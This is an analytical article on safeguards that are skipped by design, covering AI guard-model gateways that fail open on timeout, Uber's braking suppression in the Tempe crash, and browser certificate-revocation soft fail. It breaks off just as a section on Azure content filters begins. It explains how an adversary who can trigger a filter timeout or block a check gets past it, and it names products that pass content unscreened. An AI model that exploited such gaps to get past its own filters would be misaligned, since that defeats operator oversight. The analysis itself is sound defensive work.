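# Safeguards that are deliberately skipped in some conditions to protect quality or speed

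## What it means to exempt some cases from a safeguard

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to prevent, block or mark unwanted behaviour. Many safeguards have exemptions, which are conditions under which the designers chose not to apply them. Suppose a filter on another server normally has to approve a user's message before a company's chat assistant responds. If the server is too busy to answer within the time allowed, the software passes the message on unscreened, by design. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway between applications and language models, documents this as its default, so that the application stays available when a filter times out.

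The filter in such a system is often a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that classifies the main model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not. The kind of guard model that *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes screens a prompt before the main model starts processing it, so the user waits for both. "Latency" can mean that whole wait or only the part that the check adds, and the two can differ greatly. In *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a design for road traffic, the checks took at most 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases, under a limit of 150. The large models tested centrally took over four seconds by the same measure.

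An exemption's trigger is the event or input property that brings it into effect. In the chat example, the trigger is the timeout. The skip rate is the share of cases in which the safeguard did not apply. When a check cannot finish, a system that lets the case through fails open, and a system that blocks it fails closed. In Hadrian, another gateway, one line of configuration sets whether to "block" or "allow" a case after a five-second limit. The choice is easy to get wrong. For example, Fiddler, a vendor of guard models, has two settings with opposite defaults. By default, the gateway blocks a message if it cannot reach Fiddler's service, but lets the message through if it reaches the service and the check inside times out. Acteon, a gateway for automated actions, counts every failed check whether it is set to fail open or closed, so an operator who chose to fail open can see how many cases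 went through unchecked.

### Errors, bugs and decay

A safeguard that runs on every case can still miss some through ordinary error. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured this for Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. The model flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases. On a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an AI agent works with, it flagged 54% of violations and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable cases.

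Exempting content from a safeguard is harder to distinguish from failing to catch it when a designer picks the threshold. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the severity, and said it was tuning the thresholds. Someone had chosen those thresholds, and content that scored below them got through. Still, it seems wrong to call this an exemption, because the classifier did score the content and the score decided the outcome. When the check is skipped after a timeout, there is no score, so a message passes however severe it is.

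A bug can look even more like an exemption when it affects a clearly defined set of cases. In early 2026 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's office assistant, was summarising emails labelled confidential despite policies meant to prevent it from accessing them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, this happened in the Sent and Drafts folders but not in inboxes. Microsoft acknowledged an error and rolled out a fix, as Ada Derana's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* also reports. API7's gateway also leaves a whole class of documents unscreened, but does so by design. It runs no guardrail on uploaded files, whatever the customer's fail-open setting, and API7 states this in a heading in its manual.

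An outsider who sees only the behaviour cannot tell a deliberate exemption from an implementation error without a manual, the code or an admission. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines "failing open" as a product's design requiring it to fall back to a less secure state. In a note from 2008, it adds that most publicly reported cases are implementation errors, because design problems are hard to fix and people rarely report them. If that still holds, public bug reports are a poor guide to how many exemptions exist.

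Safeguards can also weaken in some cases without anyone writing an exemption. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. For the user, this works much like an exemption for long conversations, but a developer can delete an exemption rule, whereas OpenAI had to improve the models themselves. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated over 95% reliability on long conversations that OpenAI had picked for their difficulty. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further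 50% in suicide and self-harm cases, and by 16% in cases involving danger to others.

OpenAI knew of the weakness by August 2025 and chose to keep offering long conversations, so it is fair to say that the weakening was by then partly a choice. But OpenAI never set a length at which the safeguard should stop.

### Why designers make exemptions

One argument for exemptions is that a safeguard can raise more false alarms than true ones when violations are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one message in 10,000 breaks the rules, a guard model with Llama Guard's rates on the curated set would catch 85 of the 100 violations in a million messages and block about 90,000 harmless messages, more than a thousand for every violation caught. A designer who finds a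 kind of input on which nearly every alarm is false can exempt it and lose almost no protection, as long as people don't start using it for harmful messages.

Some checks will hang, so every system needs a rule for what to do when the answer is late. Hadrian describes waiting for the check as the safest option but notes that it adds latency. That delay makes a chat assistant's user impatient, while in road traffic it can make a correct answer arrive too late to be of much use.

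Outages are the strongest argument for exempting some cases from a safeguard. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors and, among other things, filters out bots. On November 18, 2025, it released a faulty update to its bot classifier, and its network failed to deliver traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the login page for its own customers relied on another of its bot checks, which also went down. Customers who were not already logged in and had no access token could not change their settings. The company's security systems also slowed its engineers' access to the tools they needed for the repair.

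Cloudflare concluded that it should not have dropped traffic by default. By May 2026 it had changed the system to fall back on the last configuration that worked and, if there is none, to fail open, letting traffic through, which the company calls "a much better outcome than downtime". In an incident report reprinted by Ventrata, a customer, Google also promised to rebuild the component that caused its June 2025 cloud outage so that it "fails open". Failing open makes sense for a bot filter, because most websites would rather let in bots for two hours than lose all their visitors for that time. TrueFoundry offers builders of AI applications the same option as a setting called "Enforce But Ignore On Error".

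Some safeguards work by changing the model's output, which can make it worse. A text watermark, for example, is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with the secret key can detect. Some watermarks skip repeated phrases to protect the quality of the text. Developers should measure this kind of damage before granting an exemption to avoid it. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT short notes about earlier warning signs in a user's conversations, it also tested their effect on everyday chats and found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the notes.

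Finally, people get around safeguards that annoy them. Smith (2012), writing about computer security, points out that decades of haranguing have not made users follow password rules. If an irritated administrator switches a safeguard off, it is skipped in every case. Exempting one case in a thousand therefore seems worthwhile if it keeps the safeguard switched on.

### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

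Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), written when many users shared one machine, sets out eight principles for designing protection. One of them, complete mediation, allows no exemptions: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a check is most likely to be late or missing. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

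Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to permit it. The argument for this is that flaws are easier to notice. A flaw in such a system tends to keep out people who should get in, and someone quickly detects the problem. If the system instead permits access unless it finds a reason to refuse, a flaw tends to let the wrong people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

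The designers' reasons for exemptions deserve caution because false alarms, delays and outages lead to complaints and lost customers, while a harmful message that slipped through during a timeout may leave no trace. A designer who weighs only the visible problems will exempt too much. MITRE similarly says that failing open typically comes from wanting to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs low, and that it gives administrators a false sense of security.

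Saltzer and Schroeder called their eight principles warnings. A design that violates one needs a careful review, which may find that the violation does not matter. One of the principles is ease of use, so they had considered that people might apply a safeguard wrongly. Smith goes further and calls complete mediation a "sensible but obsolete" view, because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs now share the decision and no single device has enough information to make it. Smith seems right about where checks sit, but this does little to excuse an exemption, because a case that one device skips is safe only if another device actually checks it.

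Smith counts fail-safe defaults among the principles that still thrive, and gives the example of a shop's back door, which stays locked against thieves but has a panic lock that lets people out in an emergency. The safe default depends on which failure would do more harm, and some recent designs follow the same logic. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding agents from sending out confidential data, blocks a prompt if its classifier has not answered within ten seconds. The stated reason is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

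*AuthGuard-R* (2026) puts a gate between a language model and the robot it controls. The gate fails closed for ordinary actions, so the robot may stop working when the network or the clock fails. But a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip, can be approved in advance, since blocking them could itself hurt someone. If the choice depends on the harm each kind of failure would do, the Cloudflare and PolicyGuard approaches are consistent, because two hours of bot traffic is temporary while a leaked password can't be made secret again.

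### Why a low skip rate says little about an adversary

How much an exemption costs also depends on how often it applies, and to whom. Let *s* be the skip rate and *d* the detection rate, the share of harmful cases that the safeguard catches when it does run. A harmful case gets past if the safeguard skips it, or if the safeguard runs and misses it. In ordinary traffic, then:

miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

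With *s* = 0.1% and *d* = 95%, this is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05, or about 5.1%, compared with 5% without any exemption. The exemption makes almost no difference for people who run into it by accident.

Suppose someone who wants to get past the safeguard can cause the trigger with probability *q*. For this person, *q* replaces *s*, and the miss rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). This is 52.5% at *q* = 0.5, and at *q* = 1 it is 100% however good the detector is. If there are only a few such people among millions of users, the measured skip rate will barely change from 0.1%.

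The miss rate can also be written as (1 − *d*) + *qd*, so the exemption adds *qd* to it. For a given *q*, an exemption therefore adds more misses when the safeguard is better. Llama Guard caught 54% of planted instructions, and an adversary with *q* = 0.5 would raise its miss rate from 46% to 73%. The same adversary would raise the 95% detector's miss rate from 5% to 52.5%, more than tenfold. Improving that detector to 99% without changing the trigger would lower the miss rate only to 50.5%. These calculations assume that the adversary's messages are no harder to detect than anyone else's, so they probably understate the miss rates.

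The value of *q* depends on the trigger. MITRE gives the example of a network switch, a device that sends each piece of traffic only to the machine it is meant for. When the switch's address table overflows, it may send all traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's. The table may seldom fill up in ordinary use, but an attacker can fill it on purpose, so *s* is tiny and *q* is close to 1. MITRE suggests limiting how many entries any one connection can add, which lowers *q*. In Cloudflare's outage, the trigger was a corrupted file that the company itself had produced. An outsider could not easily cause that, but could wait for the next outage and exploit the gap.

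Under open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, a designer should not rely on adversaries never learning of the exemption. Smith supports this principle with Claude Shannon's 1948 maxim, "The enemy knows the system." Adversaries can learn of the exemptions in TrueFoundry, Fiddler and API7 by reading the manuals.

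## The one-second braking delay in Uber's automated test car

An exemption can also do harm when nobody is trying to exploit it. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. When it eventually identified an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to.

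The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without assigning fault. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data the car recorded.

### How action suppression worked

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) or require the braking to build up faster than 5 m/s³. The software also kept its own braking within these limits. Tempe police found that the car could brake harder, averaging 0.92 times gravity on that road.

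When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay the NTSB calls "action suppression". During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there after the delay, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If it could, the software braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

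Uber told investigators that it introduced the hold because it worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make the car swerve or brake violently. Early news coverage was simpler, with KQED reporting in May 2018, from the NTSB's preliminary findings, that emergency braking was not enabled at all while the computer was driving.

### From detection to impact

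The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and used the category to predict where each would go. The NTSB's timeline shows how badly this went:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
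| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around |
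| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Operator brakes |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along a lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car did slow down before the alert, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

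The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the hold's effect. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when suppression began. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would probably still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking needed more than a second to reach full strength. Under the looser limit on build-up that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been nearer 22 mph. Removing the hold alone would only have made the alert sound a second earlier, because the software would still not have braked hard for a crash it could not prevent.

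Emergencies themselves triggered the hold, so it could become dangerous without an adversary. It was rare as a share of all driving, but it skipped the safeguard for the first second of every emergency. The miss-rate formula for ordinary traffic therefore does not apply, because it assumes that a safeguard skips dangerous cases no more often than others.

### Why only the operator was left

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

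Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

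With the factory system off, the operator was the only safeguard during the one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. After installing a tablet that made logging easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

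On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time.

The operator is only part of the explanation. The NTSB also cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and that they notice its failures less often when failures are rare. Uber had evidence of this problem in its own cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. A design that relies on a person to handle emergencies without a warning works only if that person is already watching the road.

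### How the NTSB weighed the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

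That statement does not name action suppression or misclassification, though the NTSB's analysis discusses both without assigning percentages to either. The agency found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that the software would misclassify someone crossing the road. It was less critical of action suppression, which it said "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected mainly to combining action suppression with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and it found that the lack of hard braking in those cases had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

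This seems about right. Bad classification and prediction took up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds, and the hold took up one. But the two problems are connected, because Uber added the hold when it didn't trust the software to recognise hazards. Software that unreliable will also recognise some real hazards late, when one second is most of the time left.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had removed action suppression after gradually shortening the delay and testing the effect. The software could now brake hard even when it could only make a crash less severe, and braking could build up four times as fast. It also kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

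Uber now kept the factory braking on as well. It had switched off this safeguard because it was incompatible with Uber's own system, but fixed the problem within nine months by moving its radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on which system should take priority. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

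Uber then re-ran the crash in simulation with a September 2018 version of the software. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It began braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the crash.

The result provides a lot of evidence about classification and very little about action suppression. From that distance, the car could have stopped with a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of the emergency threshold, and the old software would not have suppressed braking that gentle. To measure the harm done by the one-second delay alone, Uber would have had to remove it and leave everything else unchanged.

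### The case for holding back

Needless hard braking is dangerous too, because it gives the driver behind little time to react. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many more there would have been without the delay.

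The number of false alarms also depends on the amount of driving. Uber's fleet had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If the software had wrongly detected an emergency on one trip in 100, then without the hold the cars would have braked hard unnecessarily about 500 times on that route. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the hold, but only at speeds of up to 25 mph, and by then the company had improved other parts of the software.

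So there was a real case for delaying braking somewhat. It doesn't justify keeping the operator uninformed, since a false alert is much less dangerous than a false emergency stop, though operators may start to ignore alerts that are usually wrong. The case is also weaker once the delay ended, because the software had spent a second checking the hazard and still predicted a crash. Uber's design nevertheless ruled out hard braking at that point.

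### Rules on false activation and switching off

When the NTSB published its report, the US had no federal standard for automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted one for new cars and light trucks in 2024. NHTSA estimates in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

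NHTSA's final rule also includes a requirement on false activation, which is braking when there is no danger. The agency had proposed two tests for this. A carmaker can't simply delay every emergency stop until the software is sure, because a car at 62 mph travels 28 metres in one second, and one that waited that long would probably fail the collision tests. But a couple of track tests can cover only a few of the things that might set off the brakes on a real road.

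Carmakers don't have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate yet. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In the agency's preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, the risks Uber cited for its braking delay.

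Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the delay especially hard to understand while the government was speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalises the change. A lawsuit against the rule by the carmakers' trade association was on hold as of April 2026.

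Most new vehicles already have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from an insurance-industry safety institute, reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. However, NHTSA points out that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the promise does not cover.

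The most direct federal language on switching off a working system is in NHTSA (2023), which proposed requiring automatic emergency braking in heavy vehicles to be on whenever the vehicle is operating. The proposal is still not law, and Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* reported in July 2026 that the government planned to publish a supplementary proposal first.

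## Browser certificate checks that pass when no answer arrives

For more than a decade, most web browsers accepted a website's certificate if they got no answer when checking whether it had been cancelled. An attacker could trigger this exemption at will, whereas nobody triggered the braking delay in Uber's car on purpose.

### How a browser asked about a certificate

A website certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. A certificate authority, which browsers trust for this purpose, signs it after verifying that the applicant controls the domain. The website uses the matching private key to show each visitor's browser that it is the site the certificate names.

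Certificates expire, but many used to be valid for a year or more. An authority may have to revoke one early if someone has stolen its private key or the certificate went to the wrong party. Most revocations are routine, such as those made when a site switches to a new certificate. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, counted over 900 million valid certificates and over 8 million revoked ones in November 2024.

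Until browsers learn of a revocation, a thief with the private key can pose as the website. Authorities have long published lists of the certificates they have revoked, but these grew too long for a browser to download whenever it needed to check one entry. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard from 1999, let the browser ask about a single certificate:

1. The website sends its certificate when the browser connects.
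2. The browser finds the address of the authority's OCSP server in the certificate and sends the certificate's serial number there.
3. The server returns a signed answer: "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
4. If the answer is "good", the browser loads the page. If it is "revoked", the browser refuses.

Certificate authorities prepared their answers in advance. Ristić (2025) surveyed several popular authorities in *The Slow Death of OCSP* and found that their answers were valid for about seven days.

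### Why browsers let unanswered checks pass

When a certificate check gets no answer, a browser can either accept the certificate, which browser makers call "soft fail" (failing open), or refuse it, which they call "hard fail" (failing closed).

OCSP servers were slow and often did not respond. Ristić blames this partly on browsers, which took years to enable OCSP and gave certificate authorities little reason to invest in it. In 2012, Google reported that successful checks took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. Mozilla's *Improving Revocation* (2015) reported that checks in Firefox took about 350 milliseconds when they succeeded and timed out about 15% of the time. Insufficient Coffee (2020), a Mozilla engineer's blog, reported that the delay had fallen to about 130 milliseconds for a first connection.

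Hard fail would have blocked many working sites. Firefox often had a stored answer or received one from the website, so it needed a live query for only 17% of checks in Schanck's data. If 15% of those queries had timed out, hard fail would have refused about one connection in 40. This estimate is rough because the two percentages are about nine years apart.

Some failures were also predictable, because hotel Wi-Fi often makes guests sign in on a secure page before they can reach anything else, including the OCSP server that would confirm that the page's certificate hasn't been revoked. And if browsers required an answer, each authority's server would become a single point of failure for all the sites it had certified. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, gave the example of a six-hour outage at Verisign, then a major authority.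 He thought an outage on that scale might discourage sites from using encryption at all. Hard fail would also have given attackers a reason to overload the authorities' servers.

Langley also tested what users would see if every revocation check returned an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no warning. Firefox only removed the mark of a higher-grade certificate, and Chrome showed a small sign that Langley expected many people to ignore.

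### Langley's argument against soft fail

In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, February 2012), Langley argued for dropping the check, comparing soft fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen key against someone, an attacker has to intercept that person's connection to the real site. Usually the attacker is close to the victim, for example running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, or controls the network, as an internet provider or a government might. From either position, the attacker can also block the OCSP response, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

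In the miss-rate formula, *s*, the share of live checks that timed out in ordinary use, is 15%, and *q*, the probability that an attacker can block the answer, is close to 1. Even if OCSP servers had known of every revocation, live checks would have missed about 15% of revoked certificates in ordinary use and nearly all of them under attack.

The next day, Ralph Holz objected on a mailing list that OCSP would still work unless the attacker controlled the victim's gateway to the internet. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, replied that it was hard to imagine an attacker who could intercept traffic to a site but not to the OCSP server, since the victim's provider carries both.

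Holz was right about one kind of attacker, someone close to the website's server who can intercept traffic to the site but not the visitors' OCSP queries. The visitors' browsers therefore learn of the revocation. Langley had made this point in 2011, but argued in 2012 that such an attacker can get new certificates from other authorities. That limits revocation under hard fail too, so it isn't much of an argument against soft fail in particular.

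Soft fail also catches accidents, such as an administrator forgetting to replace a revoked certificate. Nobody is blocking the answers in that case, so most browsers that check will refuse the certificate. This is useful, but it mostly protects people who had reached the right site anyway.

Revocation checks are more useful when the attacker doesn't control the network. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley gives the example of a computer that checks the signature on a program that arrived by email. The sender may be on the other side of the world with no way to block the computer's revocation queries, so even a soft-fail check, which accepts the certificate when no answer arrives, makes the attack much harder.

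Langley considered soft fail both the only workable option for browsers and useless. In 2012, Chrome version 19 went further and stopped making these checks for almost all certificates. By Langley's argument, users lost little protection, and they were spared the delay. It is unclear how many people soft fail harmed. Ristić remarks that one doesn't really hear about attacks using stolen keys and certificates, though the victim of a successful attack would have seen an ordinary-looking page and had little to report.

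### Answers delivered by the website

Another way to avoid the delay is "stapling", which became a standard in 2006. The website fetches the signed answer from the authority and sends it with its certificate, so the browser does not have to query the authority. This also solves a privacy problem, because an OCSP query reveals to the authority which site a person is visiting, and usually travels unencrypted. Stapling reached test versions of Firefox in July 2013, according to Mozilla's *OCSP Stapling in Firefox* (2013).

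Browsers kept soft fail after stapling was introduced because many websites never stapled an answer. A browser that received none could not tell whether an attacker had removed it or the site had never sent one. Must-Staple, an extension from 2015, let a website commit to stapling in its certificate. If the answer was then missing, Firefox showed an error page that the user could not click past. This gave hard fail to websites that could keep the commitment without affecting the rest.

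Chrome and Safari never adopted Must-Staple. Ristić suggests that one reason was poor support for stapling in Apache and Nginx, two widely used web server programs. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues more certificates than any other authority, stopped offering Must-Staple in May 2025. Aas (2024), in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, explained that popular servers still handled stapling in ways that risked serious downtime. A website that opted in risked going offline, while most of its visitors used browsers that ignored Must-Staple.

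### Revocation lists stored in the browser

When Chrome stopped using OCSP, it began receiving a list of selected revocations through its update system. An attacker could defeat an OCSP check by blocking the answer during the attack, but to defeat the list, the attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment the certificate is revoked.

Sending every Chrome user a list of revoked certificates was difficult because of the list's size. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley collected 4.2 million revocations and calculated that they would take up 39 MB in Chrome's format. Five years of growth would raise that to about 300 MB, which every user would have to download and keep up to date, and Langley doubted that revocation was worth it.

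*CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed a much more compact format. Public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, so a central server can check which are revoked. The server builds a small filter that every revoked certificate passes and most valid ones fail. A second filter catches the valid ones that passed by chance, a third corrects the second filter's mistakes, and so on until none are left. Together the filters give the right answer for every certificate the server knew about, and a browser can use them without telling anyone which site it is visiting.

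Mozilla built CRLite soon afterwards, but by mid-2024 browsers using it had to download about 26 MB every ten days, too much to turn it on for everyone. Schanck, who works at Mozilla, replaced the long series of filters with two of a more compact kind and treated each authority separately, since some revoke far more of their certificates than others. This cut the size by more than half. Mozilla's August 2025 post *CRLite* puts the download at 300 kB a day, compared with 300 MB for the authorities' full lists.

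Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users with Firefox 137, in April 2025. As CRLite's share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. In August, with Firefox 142, Mozilla dropped OCSP for domain-validated certificates, for which the certificate authority verifies only that the applicant controls the domain.

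Removing the delay helped, but it wasn't enough to remove the reason for the exemption. Stapling had already removed the delay for sites that used it, but browsers kept soft fail because the answer could still be missing. With CRLite, the browser normally has the answer before the connection starts, so an attacker has nothing to block at that moment, and an outage at the certificate authority doesn't stop pages from loading.

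Some revocation checks can still pass without an answer. Among users of Firefox's test version, CRLite handled 93% of checks. Another 5% concerned certificates that the downloaded data did not cover, and 2% came from users who had not downloaded any. Schanck thinks the uncovered certificates were probably a mix of new ones and ones from private authorities. A public log may take a day to show a new certificate, so someone who tricks an authority into issuing one can use it before CRLite covers it. This matters only if the authority revokes the certificate within that time.

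Chrome's list is still selective, with about 35,000 revocations by Mozilla's count, or 1% of the total. In 2024 Chrome added revocations that certificate authorities label as key compromise, which made up about 0.3% of all revocations in a survey by Schanck that October. A short list would cover most of the danger if the labels were reliable, but Mozilla points out that about half of all revocations have no stated reason, and some site owners may prefer not to admit that they lost a key.

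A test from April 2026 suggests that browsers still miss some revoked certificates. In *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, Geoff Huston describes obtaining a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoking it the same day and waiting 48 hours. Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted it. Huston concluded that browsers store only selected revocations, which is true of Chrome but contradicts Mozilla's claim that Firefox includes them all. The delay for new certificates and Firefox's 12-hour update cycle add up to about a day and a half, so they don't fully explain the result. One certificate isn't enough to tell how common such misses are, but the result is a reason for caution about Mozilla's claim.

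### Shorter lifetimes and the end of OCSP

In 2011 Langley proposed certificates that last only a few days. To revoke one, the authority would stop renewing it. An attacker can't prevent this by blocking an answer, because the browser reads the expiry date in the certificate. Expiry also fails closed without making every connection depend on the authority's server. A site with days left on its certificate would not be affected if that server were down for a few hours.

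Let's Encrypt made short-lived certificates available to everyone in January 2026. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) gives their lifetime as 160 hours. A browser loses little by skipping the revocation check on such a certificate, because the certificate expires about as soon as a typical OCSP response did. Short-lived certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt does not plan to make them the default, because many sites have not fully automated their renewals.

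The lifetimes of ordinary certificates are shrinking more slowly. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, adopted a timetable in *Introduce Schedule of Reducing Validity and Data Reuse Periods* (2025). The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will reach 47 in March 2029. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026. Huston doubts that cutting lifetimes from 90 days to 45 will achieve much, since attackers now need minutes rather than months. That seems right for a thief who acts at once, but a shorter lifetime still limits how long a stolen key stays useful.

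OCSP is disappearing. The CA/Browser Forum made it optional for certificate authorities from March 2024, and Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. The service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown and the effort of running the service as another.

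Browsers had a replacement by then, but much other software did not. *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure* (Alden, 2025) reports that Linux has no shared store of revocations for programs other than browsers, and that many of these programs don't check for revocation at all. Those that don't check will accept a stolen certificate until it expires, even if nobody is blocking the answer.

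## Content filters that let text through when the filter is late or down

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, gives customers the model's text unfiltered if its content filter is down or too slow. Browsers behaved similarly when a certificate check returned no answer.

### A request's path through Azure's filter

Azure filters both the user's prompt and the model's answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the steps:

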